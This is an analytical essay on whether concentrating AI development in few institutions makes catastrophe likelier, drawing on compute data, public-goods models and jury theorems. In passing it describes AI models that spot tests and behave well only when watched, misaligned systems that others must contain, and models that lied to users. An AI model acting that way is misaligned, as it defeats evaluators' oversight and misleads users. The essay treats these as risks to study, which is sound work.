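# Whether concentrating knowledge and technical control in a few institutions makes catastrophe more or less likely

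## The two arguments and what they disagree about

People who agree that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe often disagree about how many institutions should be able to build it and decide what is safe. One camp wants a few careful companies, or a single government-backed project, with the skill to spot dangers and the authority to keep dangerous technology from others. The other camp wants many institutions, because a few can all be wrong at once, and then nobody outside them will be strong enough to correct them. Physicists and biologists have had similar disagreements over nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens. The disagreement over AI is harder to settle because experts do not yet agree on which of its dangers is the greatest.

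Victor Jotham Ashioya (2026), in *AI Priesthood vs AI Pluralism*, argues for the second camp that if the uncertainty about AI is real, "concentrating epistemic and technical power is not caution; it is risk." His essay divides the AI world into builders, who learn by releasing things and watching what happens, and priests, who claim special authority to say what the technology means and who may have access to it. His main example of a priesthood is Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He argues that a company that thinks AI is too dangerous to spread widely must also think it should stay at the front, because stepping back would mean losing control. In his view, its call for everyone to slow down therefore applies only to others. Ashioya works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, and he objects to concentrated authority, not to safety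 research.

Epistemic power is the ability to settle what other people treat as known, safe or dangerous. A body that writes the test every regulator uses has this power even if it owns no computers. Technical power is control of the means to build, run or withhold a technology. In AI, those means are computing power, skilled staff and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever has them can run it). Concentration means that few institutions hold one or both kinds of power. Different institutions may hold each kind, since a company that rents out a million chips may take no position on what makes a model safe.

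Ashioya also uses the term "deep uncertainty" without defining it. The idea goes back to the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for cases where people can put a probability on each outcome, as an insurer can with house fires, and "uncertainty" for cases where they cannot. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, of the American research institute RAND, gave "deep uncertainty" its usual meaning in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They call uncertainty deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, which model links actions to results, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes.

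AI fits that description fairly well. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They could say only that AI progress up to 2030 might stall, continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically.

### The case for many institutions

Ashioya's essay is short and skips some steps. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

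1. Nobody knows which of AI's supposed dangers are real, or which remedies work.
2. A concentrated institution bets on one view of the matter.
3. Once everyone depends on that institution, its view becomes costly to reverse.
4. Rival institutions try different things and expose each other's errors.
5. Society survives the errors that come to light in this way.

Hardly anyone disputes that our knowledge of what AI models can do is incomplete. Bengio and colleagues report that testing models before release has become less reliable because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go undetected.

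It is much less certain that a concentrated institution bets on one view. Ashioya fears a single institutional culture becoming global infrastructure, and that could happen. But a large organisation can also hedge by paying rival teams to work on the same problem. Whether it does depends on how its leaders treat dissent, which size alone does not determine.

The claim that relying on one view makes decisions hard to reverse describes lock-in, in which an early choice persists because changing it has become too difficult, even when people know of a better one. Bengio and colleagues, who recommend no particular policy, support this claim. They warn that governments that act too early can entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. They call this the "evidence dilemma". It is a good reason to write rules that a later government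 can revise, but it doesn't show how many institutions should write them.

Ashioya adds that a concentrated order is "far more brittle" than a messy, competitive one. A brittle system works well under expected conditions, but outside them it tends to fail suddenly and widely and to recover slowly. One common source of brittleness is monoculture, widespread reliance on the same system, method or assumptions, so that one flaw affects every user. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note that essential institutions may fail together if they come to depend on shared AI models or infrastructure, though they add that this alone does not establish a catastrophe. Ashioya also claims that history clearly shows stagnation comes from priesthoods, but he gives no example.

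He also expects competition to make models easier to inspect and challenge, and to uncover failures in parallel. Some of this is plausible, since a company gains by showing that a competitor's product is unsafe. But it also gains by keeping quiet about its own failures, and the essay does not address that.

Ashioya's argument depends mostly on a premise he never states, that society survives the errors. He wants enough openness to "correct course as we go", which makes sense only if the mistake leaves people able to correct anything. (The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related assumption when they argue for resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock, limit the harm and recover.) Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between severe disasters that people can recover from and outcomes that remove the means of recovery. The second kind might result from a catastrophe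 that moves too fast for anyone to stop, or it might come about without any disaster, if people hand over one decision after another until they have no realistic way of taking them back. Rivals would be poor at catching this gradual loss of control, because no one's product visibly fails at any point.

The argument is also in tension with itself, because if nobody knows which dangers are real, there is little basis for promising that the mistakes will be small.

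### The case for few institutions

The opposing argument starts from the harms and works back to the institutions. It too has five premises.

1. Some harms need only one actor. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with extra safeguards, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices to develop biological weapons. Such safeguards protect the public only if every company with a comparable model adopts them. This is a weakest-link risk, one that comes true if any one actor fails.

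2. More actors mean more chances of such a harm. The case for nonproliferation, which means limiting the number of actors who can obtain a dangerous capability, rests largely on this step.

3. Rivalry erodes caution. A company that holds back a model for another month of tests may lose customers to one that does not. Sienicki and Sienicki treat competitive deployment as a route to catastrophe in its own right, alongside misaligned systems, human misuse and organisational failure.

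4. Scarce expertise works better when institutions pool it. Few people know how to test an advanced model for dangerous abilities. If a dozen companies divide them up, each gets a thin team and sees part of the picture.

5. A concentrated institution can still be checked, by a government, a court, an auditor or its own staff.

A finding from October 2026 gives some support to the first two premises. *Open-weight models*, an index of work by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. Anyone can download GLM-5.3's weights, and no company can recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. But getting fixes to users sooner could reduce the risk without restricting anyone's model. More actors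 also means more defenders, so the second premise is reliable only for harms that defenders cannot stop or repair.

The ignorance that both camps admit limits the value of pooling expertise. Experts who work together will find more of the dangers they know to look for. But if they share a wrong idea of where the danger lies, concentrating them in one institution makes it less likely that someone will find the right one by chance.

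The premise about checks is the most open to challenge of the five. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) estimates a 23% or so chance that fewer than 25 people end up in control of humanity's future, assuming that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The forecaster describes the figure as a mix of gut estimates and a simple model fed by more gut estimates. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because a government can see such a company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it, which supports the premise. But most of the 23% involves a head of government, so on this estimate the leaders who are supposed to check AI companies are a greater risk than the heads of those companies.

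Recent practice in the United States also gives the premise little support. On September 29, 2026, the heads of the largest American AI companies signed an accord at the White House on how to police themselves. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing penalties. Görgen is a critic of the accord, but if his description is right, the check is mostly nominal.

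### Where they part

The two arguments contradict each other less than their advocates tend to think, because each can be right about a different danger. If a popular model gives bad medical advice, patients are better off when rival models exist and somebody compares them. But every additional holder of a model's weights is a problem if that model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Under deep uncertainty, planners don't know which kind of danger is coming, so they can't use this distinction to choose between concentrating and distributing control.

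The disagreement comes down to what each side expects to happen. Pluralists expect people to notice the worst mistakes early and the harm to reach a limited number of people, while their opponents expect at least one mistake that is noticed late and harms many more. Pluralists also expect a dominant institution to stop listening, but their opponents trust that somebody can make it listen.

Both camps also talk about the number of institutions, when much of their reasoning depends on how alike those institutions are. These are separate matters, since institutions can be alike or different whether there are few of them or many.

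| | Similar approaches | Different approaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Few institutions** | Two labs with the same methods and the same safety tests. A mistake reaches everyone, and no outsider has the means to catch it. | One organisation with rival teams, such as the Manhattan Project. Errors can surface inside it if the leadership listens. |
| **Many institutions** | Dozens of companies that build on one base model or rent from one cloud provider. The market looks varied and can still fail all at once. | Many labs with different designs, data and tests. Comparison brings errors to light, and each lab is one more place where something can go wrong. |

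Ashioya favours the bottom right-hand cell, many institutions with real disagreement among them. But his argument about shared assumptions supports the whole right-hand column, which includes a single organisation with real disagreement inside it. To conclude that many institutions are better, he also has to claim that disagreement inside one organisation does not last.

In Ashioya's own history of the industry, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began as a corrective to the power of labs such as DeepMind, and Anthropic began as a counterweight to OpenAI. Each was then drawn towards guardianship in the same way. If he is right, the number of labs went up while their outlook stayed much the same, which is the case in the bottom left-hand cell. The danger there is common-mode failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail from one shared cause. Researchers can measure how often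 models from different companies make the same errors.

### How concentrated AI is now

Epistemic power is hard to measure. The closest figure is that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues add that most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to legally require some of the practices. Companies therefore still largely decide for themselves what counts as safe enough.

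Technical power is easier to measure, as long as we separate three activities: development (making models), provision of services (running them for customers), and control over use (deciding what a model does once it is running). Two people can both be right when one calls AI highly concentrated because a few companies make the best models, and the other calls it dispersed because a billion people decide what to ask of them.

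AI development depends on compute, the specialised computing power that companies use to train and run models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025, in units equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. OpenAI was using about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab just under 1 million and SpaceXAI about 0.6 million. DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, so OpenAI may not have been using the most. All five are frontier labs, companies that develop models at or near the highest level of capability, and none is far ahead of all the others in compute. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, with OpenAI using 10% to 15%. The list doesn't include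 Chinese labs, but Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips.

Ownership of AI compute looks much more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Google therefore rents compute to Anthropic, which competes with Google's own AI lab. These suppliers have technical power over OpenAI and Anthropic because they can withhold compute.

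Know-how has spread much further than hardware. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. An October 2025 estimate put the lag at around three months. The gap is now 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the lag looks longer in points than in months. It also varies by skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The cyber lag matters most for nonproliferation because it suggests how long a dangerous ability might stay in a few hands after the first lab develops it.

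Commentators disagree about how much competition there is among AI developers. In Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, the economist Noah Smith quotes his colleague Jason Furman, who calls the leading edge of AI "fiercely competitive". Smith himself writes that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to dominate the business of making and renting out models, while Meta and xAI struggle to keep up. The compute figures do not settle this disagreement, because a company with fewer chips may use them better or sell to richer customers.

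Services are also concentrated, at least in cloud infrastructure. Amazon had 26% of the world market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to Synergy Research Group figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). AI accounts for only about a third of that market, so these shares are a rough guide. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports that Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time, and ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) puts their shares at 2% and 3%. The three big clouds also offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models alongside open-weight ones. A customer who switches between rival models may therefore stay in the same data centre, and an outage there would cut off access to both.

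IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has reached a billion consumer users, and Epoch AI puts the number for OpenAI's products at about the same.

Those users hold much of the control over use because they choose the tasks. The provider keeps some control by deciding which requests the model refuses and how it behaves by default, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change those settings too. Control over use is therefore the most dispersed of the three at present.

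That may not last. Since the middle of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents, which are assistants that act on a person's behalf. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, thinks these companies want a single assistant to stand between people and most of what they do online, from buying groceries to reading news and using government services. Colville grants that competition among the six restrains abuse as long as people can easily leave, but he worries that they won't be able to. Google's assistant draws on 29 Google products and Microsoft's draws on 18 of its own, and someone whose mail, calendar and documents all feed one agent will find switching tedious. This is a forecast about products that are only months old, but it describes how control could concentrate in a few companies even if the number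 of competitors stayed the same.

The rest of the market isn't settled either. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four futures that differ in how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. The frontier labs earn the profits of an oligopoly in only one of the four, where each generation of models needs more capital than the last and the models stay distinct. Where models become cheap and interchangeable, value moves to the companies that build applications on top of them. The companies that supply chips and computing power do well in all four.

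## When more actors lower the chance of catastrophe and when they raise it

If one AI developer's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, each additional developer adds to the risk. But when one competent developer can prevent a catastrophe for everybody, having more developers makes it more likely that at least one will succeed.

Economists draw this distinction for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they helped to provide them. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) shows that the amount of a public good isn't always the sum of what people contribute. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that any one person provides, while under a best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates both rules with the defence of a city. A single wall protects the city only as well as its lowest point,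 but if the city has several walls, only the highest one matters. In a best-shot problem, disaster therefore happens only if every actor fails.

The economist Scott Barrett applied the distinction to global problems in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). In a review of the book, Anomaly (2009) gives the example that one country could build a missile system to divert an asteroid on behalf of everyone. Eradicating polio, by contrast, requires every country to take part. Anomaly notes that climate change isn't a weakest-link problem, because Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter. Similarly, a careless start-up doesn't undermine AI safety if its models can't do serious harm.

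### Four labs instead of one

To put numbers on this, suppose that each of n labs fails with probability p, and that one lab's failure has no bearing on another's. The chance that they all succeed is (1 − p)^n, which gives two formulas:

P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

P(all fail) = p^n

If p = 0.1, a single lab fails 10% of the time. With four labs, the chance that at least one fails is 34.4%, and the chance that all four fail is 0.01%. Adding three labs therefore more than triples the risk in a weakest-link problem and makes failure in a best-shot problem a thousand times less likely.

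Returning to a single lab would bring the weakest-link risk back to 10%. So would keeping all four labs and cutting each one's failure rate to 1 − 0.9^(1/4), or about 2.6%, roughly a quarter of what it was. Making every lab that reliable is demanding, but sometimes there is no alternative to improving each actor, since nobody can reduce the number of countries to make a disease easier to eradicate. In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett describes how the campaign against smallpox narrowly succeeded. The poor countries where the disease persisted paid two thirds of the cost of eliminating it within their borders, and about $100 million of outside money helped to cover the rest.

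The formula leaves out differences between labs. In Varian's model, the reliability of a weakest-link system depends on whoever gains least from safety relative to its cost to them. Adding more people changes nothing if everyone is identical, but if they differ, a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom care is very expensive, which makes the system less reliable. More labs therefore mean more chances of bad luck and a greater chance that one of them is exceptionally careless. A legal minimum standard of care can help with carelessness. Varian shows that, in theory, the right level of care becomes a stable outcome if courts make anyone who falls below it pay for the damage.

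The figure of 0.01% also overstates the benefit of having more labs, because it assumes that each lab tries as hard as it would alone. When one success is enough, each lab may be tempted to leave the work to others. Hirshleifer found that people underprovide best-shot goods more than ordinary public goods, and weakest-link goods less. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this pattern in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, although they note that people generally free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts. Still, free riding would have to be extreme to cancel out the benefit of having more labs. Four independent labs would do as well as one even if free riding raised each lab's failure rate from 10% to 56%.

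### When nobody knows the failure rate

A bigger problem with both formulas is that nobody knows p. Suppose that all four labs rely on the same kind of safety training. There is a 90% chance that it basically works, in which case each lab fails with probability 0.02. There is a 10% chance that it has a flaw nobody has noticed, in which case each lab fails with probability 0.82. The average failure rate is still 0.1, because 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.1. But the results for four labs are very different:

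P(at least one fails) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.98^4) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.18^4) ≈ 17%

P(all fail) = 0.9 × 0.02^4 + 0.1 × 0.82^4 ≈ 4.5%

| Number of labs | At least one fails (p known) | All fail (p known) | At least one fails (p uncertain) | All fail (p uncertain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% | 13.2% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 0.01% | 17.0% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 0.00000001% | 26.5% | 1.4% |

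The labs' outcomes are correlated in this example because we don't know whether the method they all use is flawed, not because one lab's failure causes another's. If one lab fails, the chance that the method is flawed rises from 10% to 82%, and the chance that any other given lab will fail rises to 68%. If the first lab succeeds, the chance that any other given lab will fail drops to 3.6%. Someone who doesn't know p therefore can't treat the four labs' outcomes as independent.

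Shared uncertainty always makes it more likely that all the labs fail and more likely that they all succeed, whatever numbers are used. Both p^n and (1 − p)^n curve upwards as p varies, so spreading p out around the same average raises the average of each (Jensen's inequality).

This weakens the simplest claim on each side. Having four labs instead of one still lowers the risk in a best-shot problem, as pluralists claim, but by about half rather than by the factor of a thousand that the simple formula gives. Having four labs still raises a weakest-link risk, as advocates of concentration claim, but from 10% to 17% rather than to 34%.

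Ordinary care also reduces risk less than the first calculation suggested. About 10 of the 17 percentage points come from the case where the method is flawed, so the weakest-link risk would still be 10% even if all four labs were careful enough never to fail with a sound method. Lowering it further would require finding the flaw or having some labs use a method without it.

Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents call this "state-of-knowledge correlation", a term that appears in guidance from EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. It differs from physical dependence, such as near-identical parts that stand close together failing together in an earthquake, which the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has studied. Wilson and Hunt (2000) argue that correcting for shared ignorance exaggerates how often a group of components fails, and that treating the components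 as uncorrelated is more realistic. That may be reasonable for pumps and valves, whose long service records leave a narrow range of plausible failure rates, but advanced AI has no such record. In the example here, treating the labs as uncorrelated would understate the chance that all four fail by a factor of about 450.

### Is it lucky that the labs are alike?

If similar labs tend to fail together, similarity might lower the chance of catastrophe. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate the risks of AI, argues that we are lucky the leading labs build AI in much the same way. They train the same type of neural network on similar internet text, with the same training objective, to make similar products. If four labs use the same method, humanity dies out only if that method is dangerous enough, but if they use four different methods, any of the four could be fatal. On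 this view, secrecy between labs does harm because it lets their methods diverge.

If the four labs were so alike that they always failed together, the weakest-link risk, or the chance that at least one fails, would drop from 34.4% to 10%. But the chance that all of them fail would rise from 0.01% to 10%. Similarity therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe when one failure is enough to cause it, but raises the risk when a lab that got things right could have helped prevent it.

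The commenter's argument also requires the shared method to be no more dangerous than the average alternative. This isn't guaranteed, because labs copy a method mainly for producing capable models, and the most capable method need not be the safest.

The commenter has a second argument, which I find more persuasive in substance than the first because it doesn't depend on correlation at all.

If every lab uses the same kind of system, safety researchers need to study only one kind, and a flaw they find in one lab's models will probably matter to every lab. That lowers p for everyone. But an attacker's discoveries carry over just as easily. In the preliminary paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) analyze a large group of AI agents built on one underlying model. They find that adding more agents cannot reduce risk below a minimum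 level created by the shared model.

### Drawing from the urn

A critic made a related argument for a single AI project in the comments on Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). In that paper, Davidson and Hadshar looked at proposals to merge Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. They tentatively concluded that a merger would do more harm than good. The critic replied that they had overlooked how many gambles each option involves.

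The critic compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn, where some balls are aligned systems and others are misaligned. More projects mean more draws. If each draw independently carries a 5% risk, four draws carry a combined risk of about 19%. The critic would draw as rarely as possible, inspect each ball carefully, and use any aligned AI to improve the odds before drawing again. This argument applies Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some technology might by default destroy any civilisation that discovers it. It differs from the unilateralist's curse, where the danger comes from the most optimistic of several actors going ahead alone.

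The argument depends on the premise that one bad ball does more harm than a good ball can prevent. The critic defends this premise by claiming that attackers have the advantage, so humanity would lose if some actors tried to destroy it and equally well-resourced actors tried to protect it. People die easily, extortion would probably work on them, and assassins have killed about 8% of American presidents in office. An aligned AI that arrives three months before a misaligned one would therefore not help much.

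But the number of draws can differ from the number of projects. A single project that trains ten generations of models draws ten times, and a regulator could limit how often several projects draw. The critic would call regulation that strict a form of centralisation. One of the two authors answered that they use the word only for a single project that does all the initial training of models, because their concern is sole control of the technology.

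Their main disagreement is about whether aligned AIs can contain misaligned ones. The author compared five projects, two of which have solved alignment, with a single project that has a 40% chance of solving it, and thought the five were safer. Suppose a lone misaligned AI always causes catastrophe and a lone aligned one never does. The single project then has a 40% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The five avoid it whenever the two aligned AIs can contain the other three, so they are safer if the chance of containment is above 40%.

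The same reasoning works for the four labs. Let c be the chance that the labs that succeed can contain the ones that fail, and assume for simplicity that it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. Then:

P(catastrophe) = P(all fail) + (1 − c) × [P(at least one fails) − P(all fail)]

When p is known to be 0.1, four labs are safer than one if c is above about 71%. When p is uncertain as described earlier, the threshold falls to about 56%. The threshold for two labs to be safer than one is 50% in both cases. In a later comment, the author guessed that two projects are probably better than either one or six. With p known, that is correct for any c between 50% and about 97%. With p uncertain, it is correct only between 50% and about 65%.

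The urn argument holds if one system can do irreversible harm before anyone can stop it, but not if rivals can reliably contain or repair the damage. Nagaraj and Lee similarly find that only prevention works against irreversible harm, but this follows from their assumption that review can't intercept the irreversible action, so it doesn't show which AI harms are of that kind. The critic's claim about attackers doesn't settle it either, because attackers and defenders may have unequal resources. In Varian's model of an attacker and a defender, the attacker gives up if defence costs little enough relative to what the defender stands to lose.

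According to the reply, the effect of having more actors will probably change over time. Now and for the next few years, one good project can help more than one bad project can harm, for example by producing convincing evidence that standard training leads to AI that seeks power. That could easily reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world.

The critic's argument is already strong for stolen model weights, since nobody can take back a copy. The critic supposes that hackers have a 50% chance of breaking into a single project. With three projects, the hackers have to divide their efforts, so their chance against each falls to 33%, but they still have a 70% chance of breaking into at least one. Splitting the project would reduce the risk of theft only if the chance for each fell below about 21%. The critic made these numbers up, and the calculation assumes that the break-ins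 are independent. If the three projects ran the same vulnerable software, hackers who broke into one would be more likely to break into the others too. With the chance against each still at 33%, the chance of at least one theft would then be lower than 70%.

### Four hard cases

Real dangers often combine both structures, so the right number of actors can differ from one stage to the next.

Preventing a pathogen leak is a weakest-link problem because, as Barrett points out, a release in any country leaves all the others vulnerable. He expects countries to spend too little on prevention, because each receives only a fraction of the benefit and can't rely on the rest, and to put more money into limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. This is more pessimistic than Hirshleifer's finding that weakest-link goods suffer less from free riding, but the two views are compatible,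 since people who match one another's efforts can settle on a low level of care as well as a high one. Responding to a leak is partly a best-shot problem, because a single successful vaccine could help everyone. It therefore makes sense for few laboratories to hold the pathogen and many to be able to develop a vaccine, although some vaccine research needs the pathogen itself.

With a misaligned AI that others could contain, the outcome depends on c. To contain it, the other labs need aligned systems that are capable enough and fast enough. Alignment is the hard condition to meet if all the labs use the same method. In the example with uncertain p, if one lab's AI is misaligned, each other lab's AI has a 68% chance of being misaligned too. Extra labs are much more useful here if they use a different approach, which is the opposite of what the LessWrong commenter would prefer.

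Finding an alignment method is a pure best-shot problem, but getting every lab with a dangerous model to use it is a weakest-link problem. Polio has the same two stages: researchers in one country developed the vaccines, but eradication still depends on every country. The urn critic doubts that companies would give such valuable knowledge to competitors. The author replied that customers would prefer an aligned AI to a misaligned one, which would push other labs to catch up. The critic later pointed out that many customers, the critic included, had switched to more capable models that blatantly lied to them. The author agreed that this counted somewhat against relying on customers.

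A flawed safety standard can make the number of labs almost irrelevant. If every lab follows the same standard, adding another lab gives little protection against a danger that the standard misses. Several competing standards would make it more likely that somebody notices the gap, but they would also let a careless lab choose the laxest one. A bad standard may not disappear by itself, because standards are prone to lock-in. Barrett gives the QWERTY keyboard as an example. A common minimum that leaves labs and outside testers free to add other tests partly avoids both problems, because it raises safety at the weakest lab without limiting everyone to the same tests.

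## Do many independent groups reach the truth more reliably than one?

Several competing safety standards are better than one only if somebody uses the extra ones to find what the first one missed. More generally, the case for many institutions depends on the assumption that rivals try different things and expose each other's errors. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have built models of when groups do this. The models support the assumption, but most do so only under conditions that AI research may not meet.

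### Votes that share their mistakes

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the oldest result in 1785. It applies to a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote, where each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right and members make mistakes independently. A larger group is then more likely to be right than a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and a very large group is almost certain to be right.

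If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

P(majority of 3 is right) = 0.7^3 + 3 × 0.7^2 × 0.3 = 78.4%

If eleven members are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 92% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is no more reliable than a single member and is right only 70% of the time.

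Votes in real groups are partly correlated. In *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992), the political scientist Krishna Ladha showed that very large groups still become almost infallible if the average correlation between votes is small enough. He saw this as an argument for free speech, which exposes voters to different sources and so makes their mistakes less correlated. But Kaniovski (2008) proved that when votes are positively correlated, adding members to a small jury can make it less accurate until it reaches a certain size, after which adding more makes it more accurate. Five safety reviewers could therefore be less accurate than three, even where fifty would be more accurate.

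Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019) argue in *Jury Theorems* that Condorcet's two premises, that voters err independently and that they are competent, are hard to justify together, because the circumstances that make voters' errors independent tend to be ones in which they can't all be assumed competent. Suppose, for example, that each expert is right 85% of the time on the 80% of questions where the available evidence points the right way, but only 10% of the time on the other 20%, where it misleads everyone. Across all the questions, each expert is right 70% of the time and so counts as competent, but the experts' errors are not independent. Their errors are independent if we consider only the misleading questions, but the experts are not competent on those.

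| Group size | Independent errors | Fully shared errors | Evidence that sometimes misleads everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 70% | 75.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 70% | 79.8% |
| Very large | almost 100% | 70% | 80% |

Adding experts cancels out individual errors but not evidence that misleads all of them, so the last column never rises above 80%. Eleven experts already get nearly all of the benefit. This fits Dietrich and Spiekermann's view of jury theorems in general. They accept that larger groups are more reliable, but they think the conclusion that huge groups are infallible comes from unjustified premises.

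AI testing could plausibly produce misleading evidence. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, eleven testers with similar methods will see the same reassuring behaviour as one. A twelfth tester who examines the model's internal workings might provide more useful evidence than all eleven.

People can also start with independent evidence and then disregard it. Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) describes a game in which players privately draw three marbles each from a bag and announce in turn whether they think it holds more red or more blue. Suppose you draw two blue and one red, but the three players before you have all said red. The first of them must have drawn at least two reds, which already cancels out your draw. So you say red, and so does everyone after you. The third player would have said red whatever they drew, so you learned almost nothing from their announcement.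 Economists call this an information cascade, and experiments with paid volunteers have largely confirmed that groups in this position fail to use much of what their members know. A government that hears from five agencies that a model is safe should therefore ask how many of them tested it before hearing what the others thought.

### How a community abandons a good idea

The jury theorem takes the evidence as given, but researchers choose what to study, and once they have all dropped an idea, they stop gathering evidence about it. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) uses a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal to show how researchers can abandon a good idea even when they all reason well.

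His introductory example has four medical researchers who each choose between an established treatment and a new one. They already know how well the old treatment works, so only trials of the new one can help them learn which is better. At the start, they put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment that looks best, so only two of them try the new one. The new treatment is better, but both trials happen to go slightly badly. Each trial's result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. When the researchers share these results, each of them multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by (0.4/0.6)^2, or 4/9. Even the most optimistic researcher drops from 0.66 to 0.46, so they all use the old treatment from then on and never discover their mistake.

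This bad luck happens 16% of the time. But if the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own trial, her confidence would have dropped to about 0.56 and she would have run another trial.

Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds. In each round, every researcher tries the option that looks best, then uses Bayes' rule to update their beliefs on their own result and those of the colleagues they are connected to. A run ends when everyone has given up on the better option or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure of it. He compared a ring, in which each researcher sees the results of two neighbours, with a complete network, in which everyone sees everyone's results. The ring reached the truth more often at every size he tried, but the complete network reached it faster. He also tested every possible network of six people. In four of the five most reliable ones, removing any link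 would have split the group in two. When only one person was still trying the better option, that person was almost three times as likely to abandon it in the next round in a highly connected group as in a sparse one.

This happened in research on stomach ulcers. Physicians had suspected since 1875 that bacteria cause ulcers, and some had reported success with antibiotics. In 1954 a respected gastroenterologist examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there, because the stain he used doesn't show the relevant species well. Most researchers then turned to stomach acid. The bacterial theory revived only after Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979 and his colleague Barry Marshall drank a solution of them, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The field had given one careful study too much influence over later research, which can happen without anyone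 behaving badly.

Variety is useful only for a while, because a community that never settles a question hasn't learned the answer. In a 2010 version of the model, stubbornness protected the better option about as well as poor communication did, because stubborn researchers didn't abandon it after bad early results. But researchers who were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree within the simulation's 10,000 rounds.

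This complicates Ashioya's case for having many labs and keeping their work open to inspection. In these simulations, openness lets a whole community make the same mistake. By the same logic, labs that keep their results secret would protect variety, but they would also hide evidence of danger from people who need it.

However, sparse communication helps only when there are few researchers, little data in each round and hardly any difference between the options. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reports reruns of the simulations with a much wider range of settings. The original runs compared options that succeed 50% and 50.1% of the time. When the better option succeeds 51% of the time, the ring's advantage over the complete network shrinks to about 2 percentage points, and from 53% it effectively disappears. Large groups hardly benefit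 either. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the complete network was right 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the ring 1,977.

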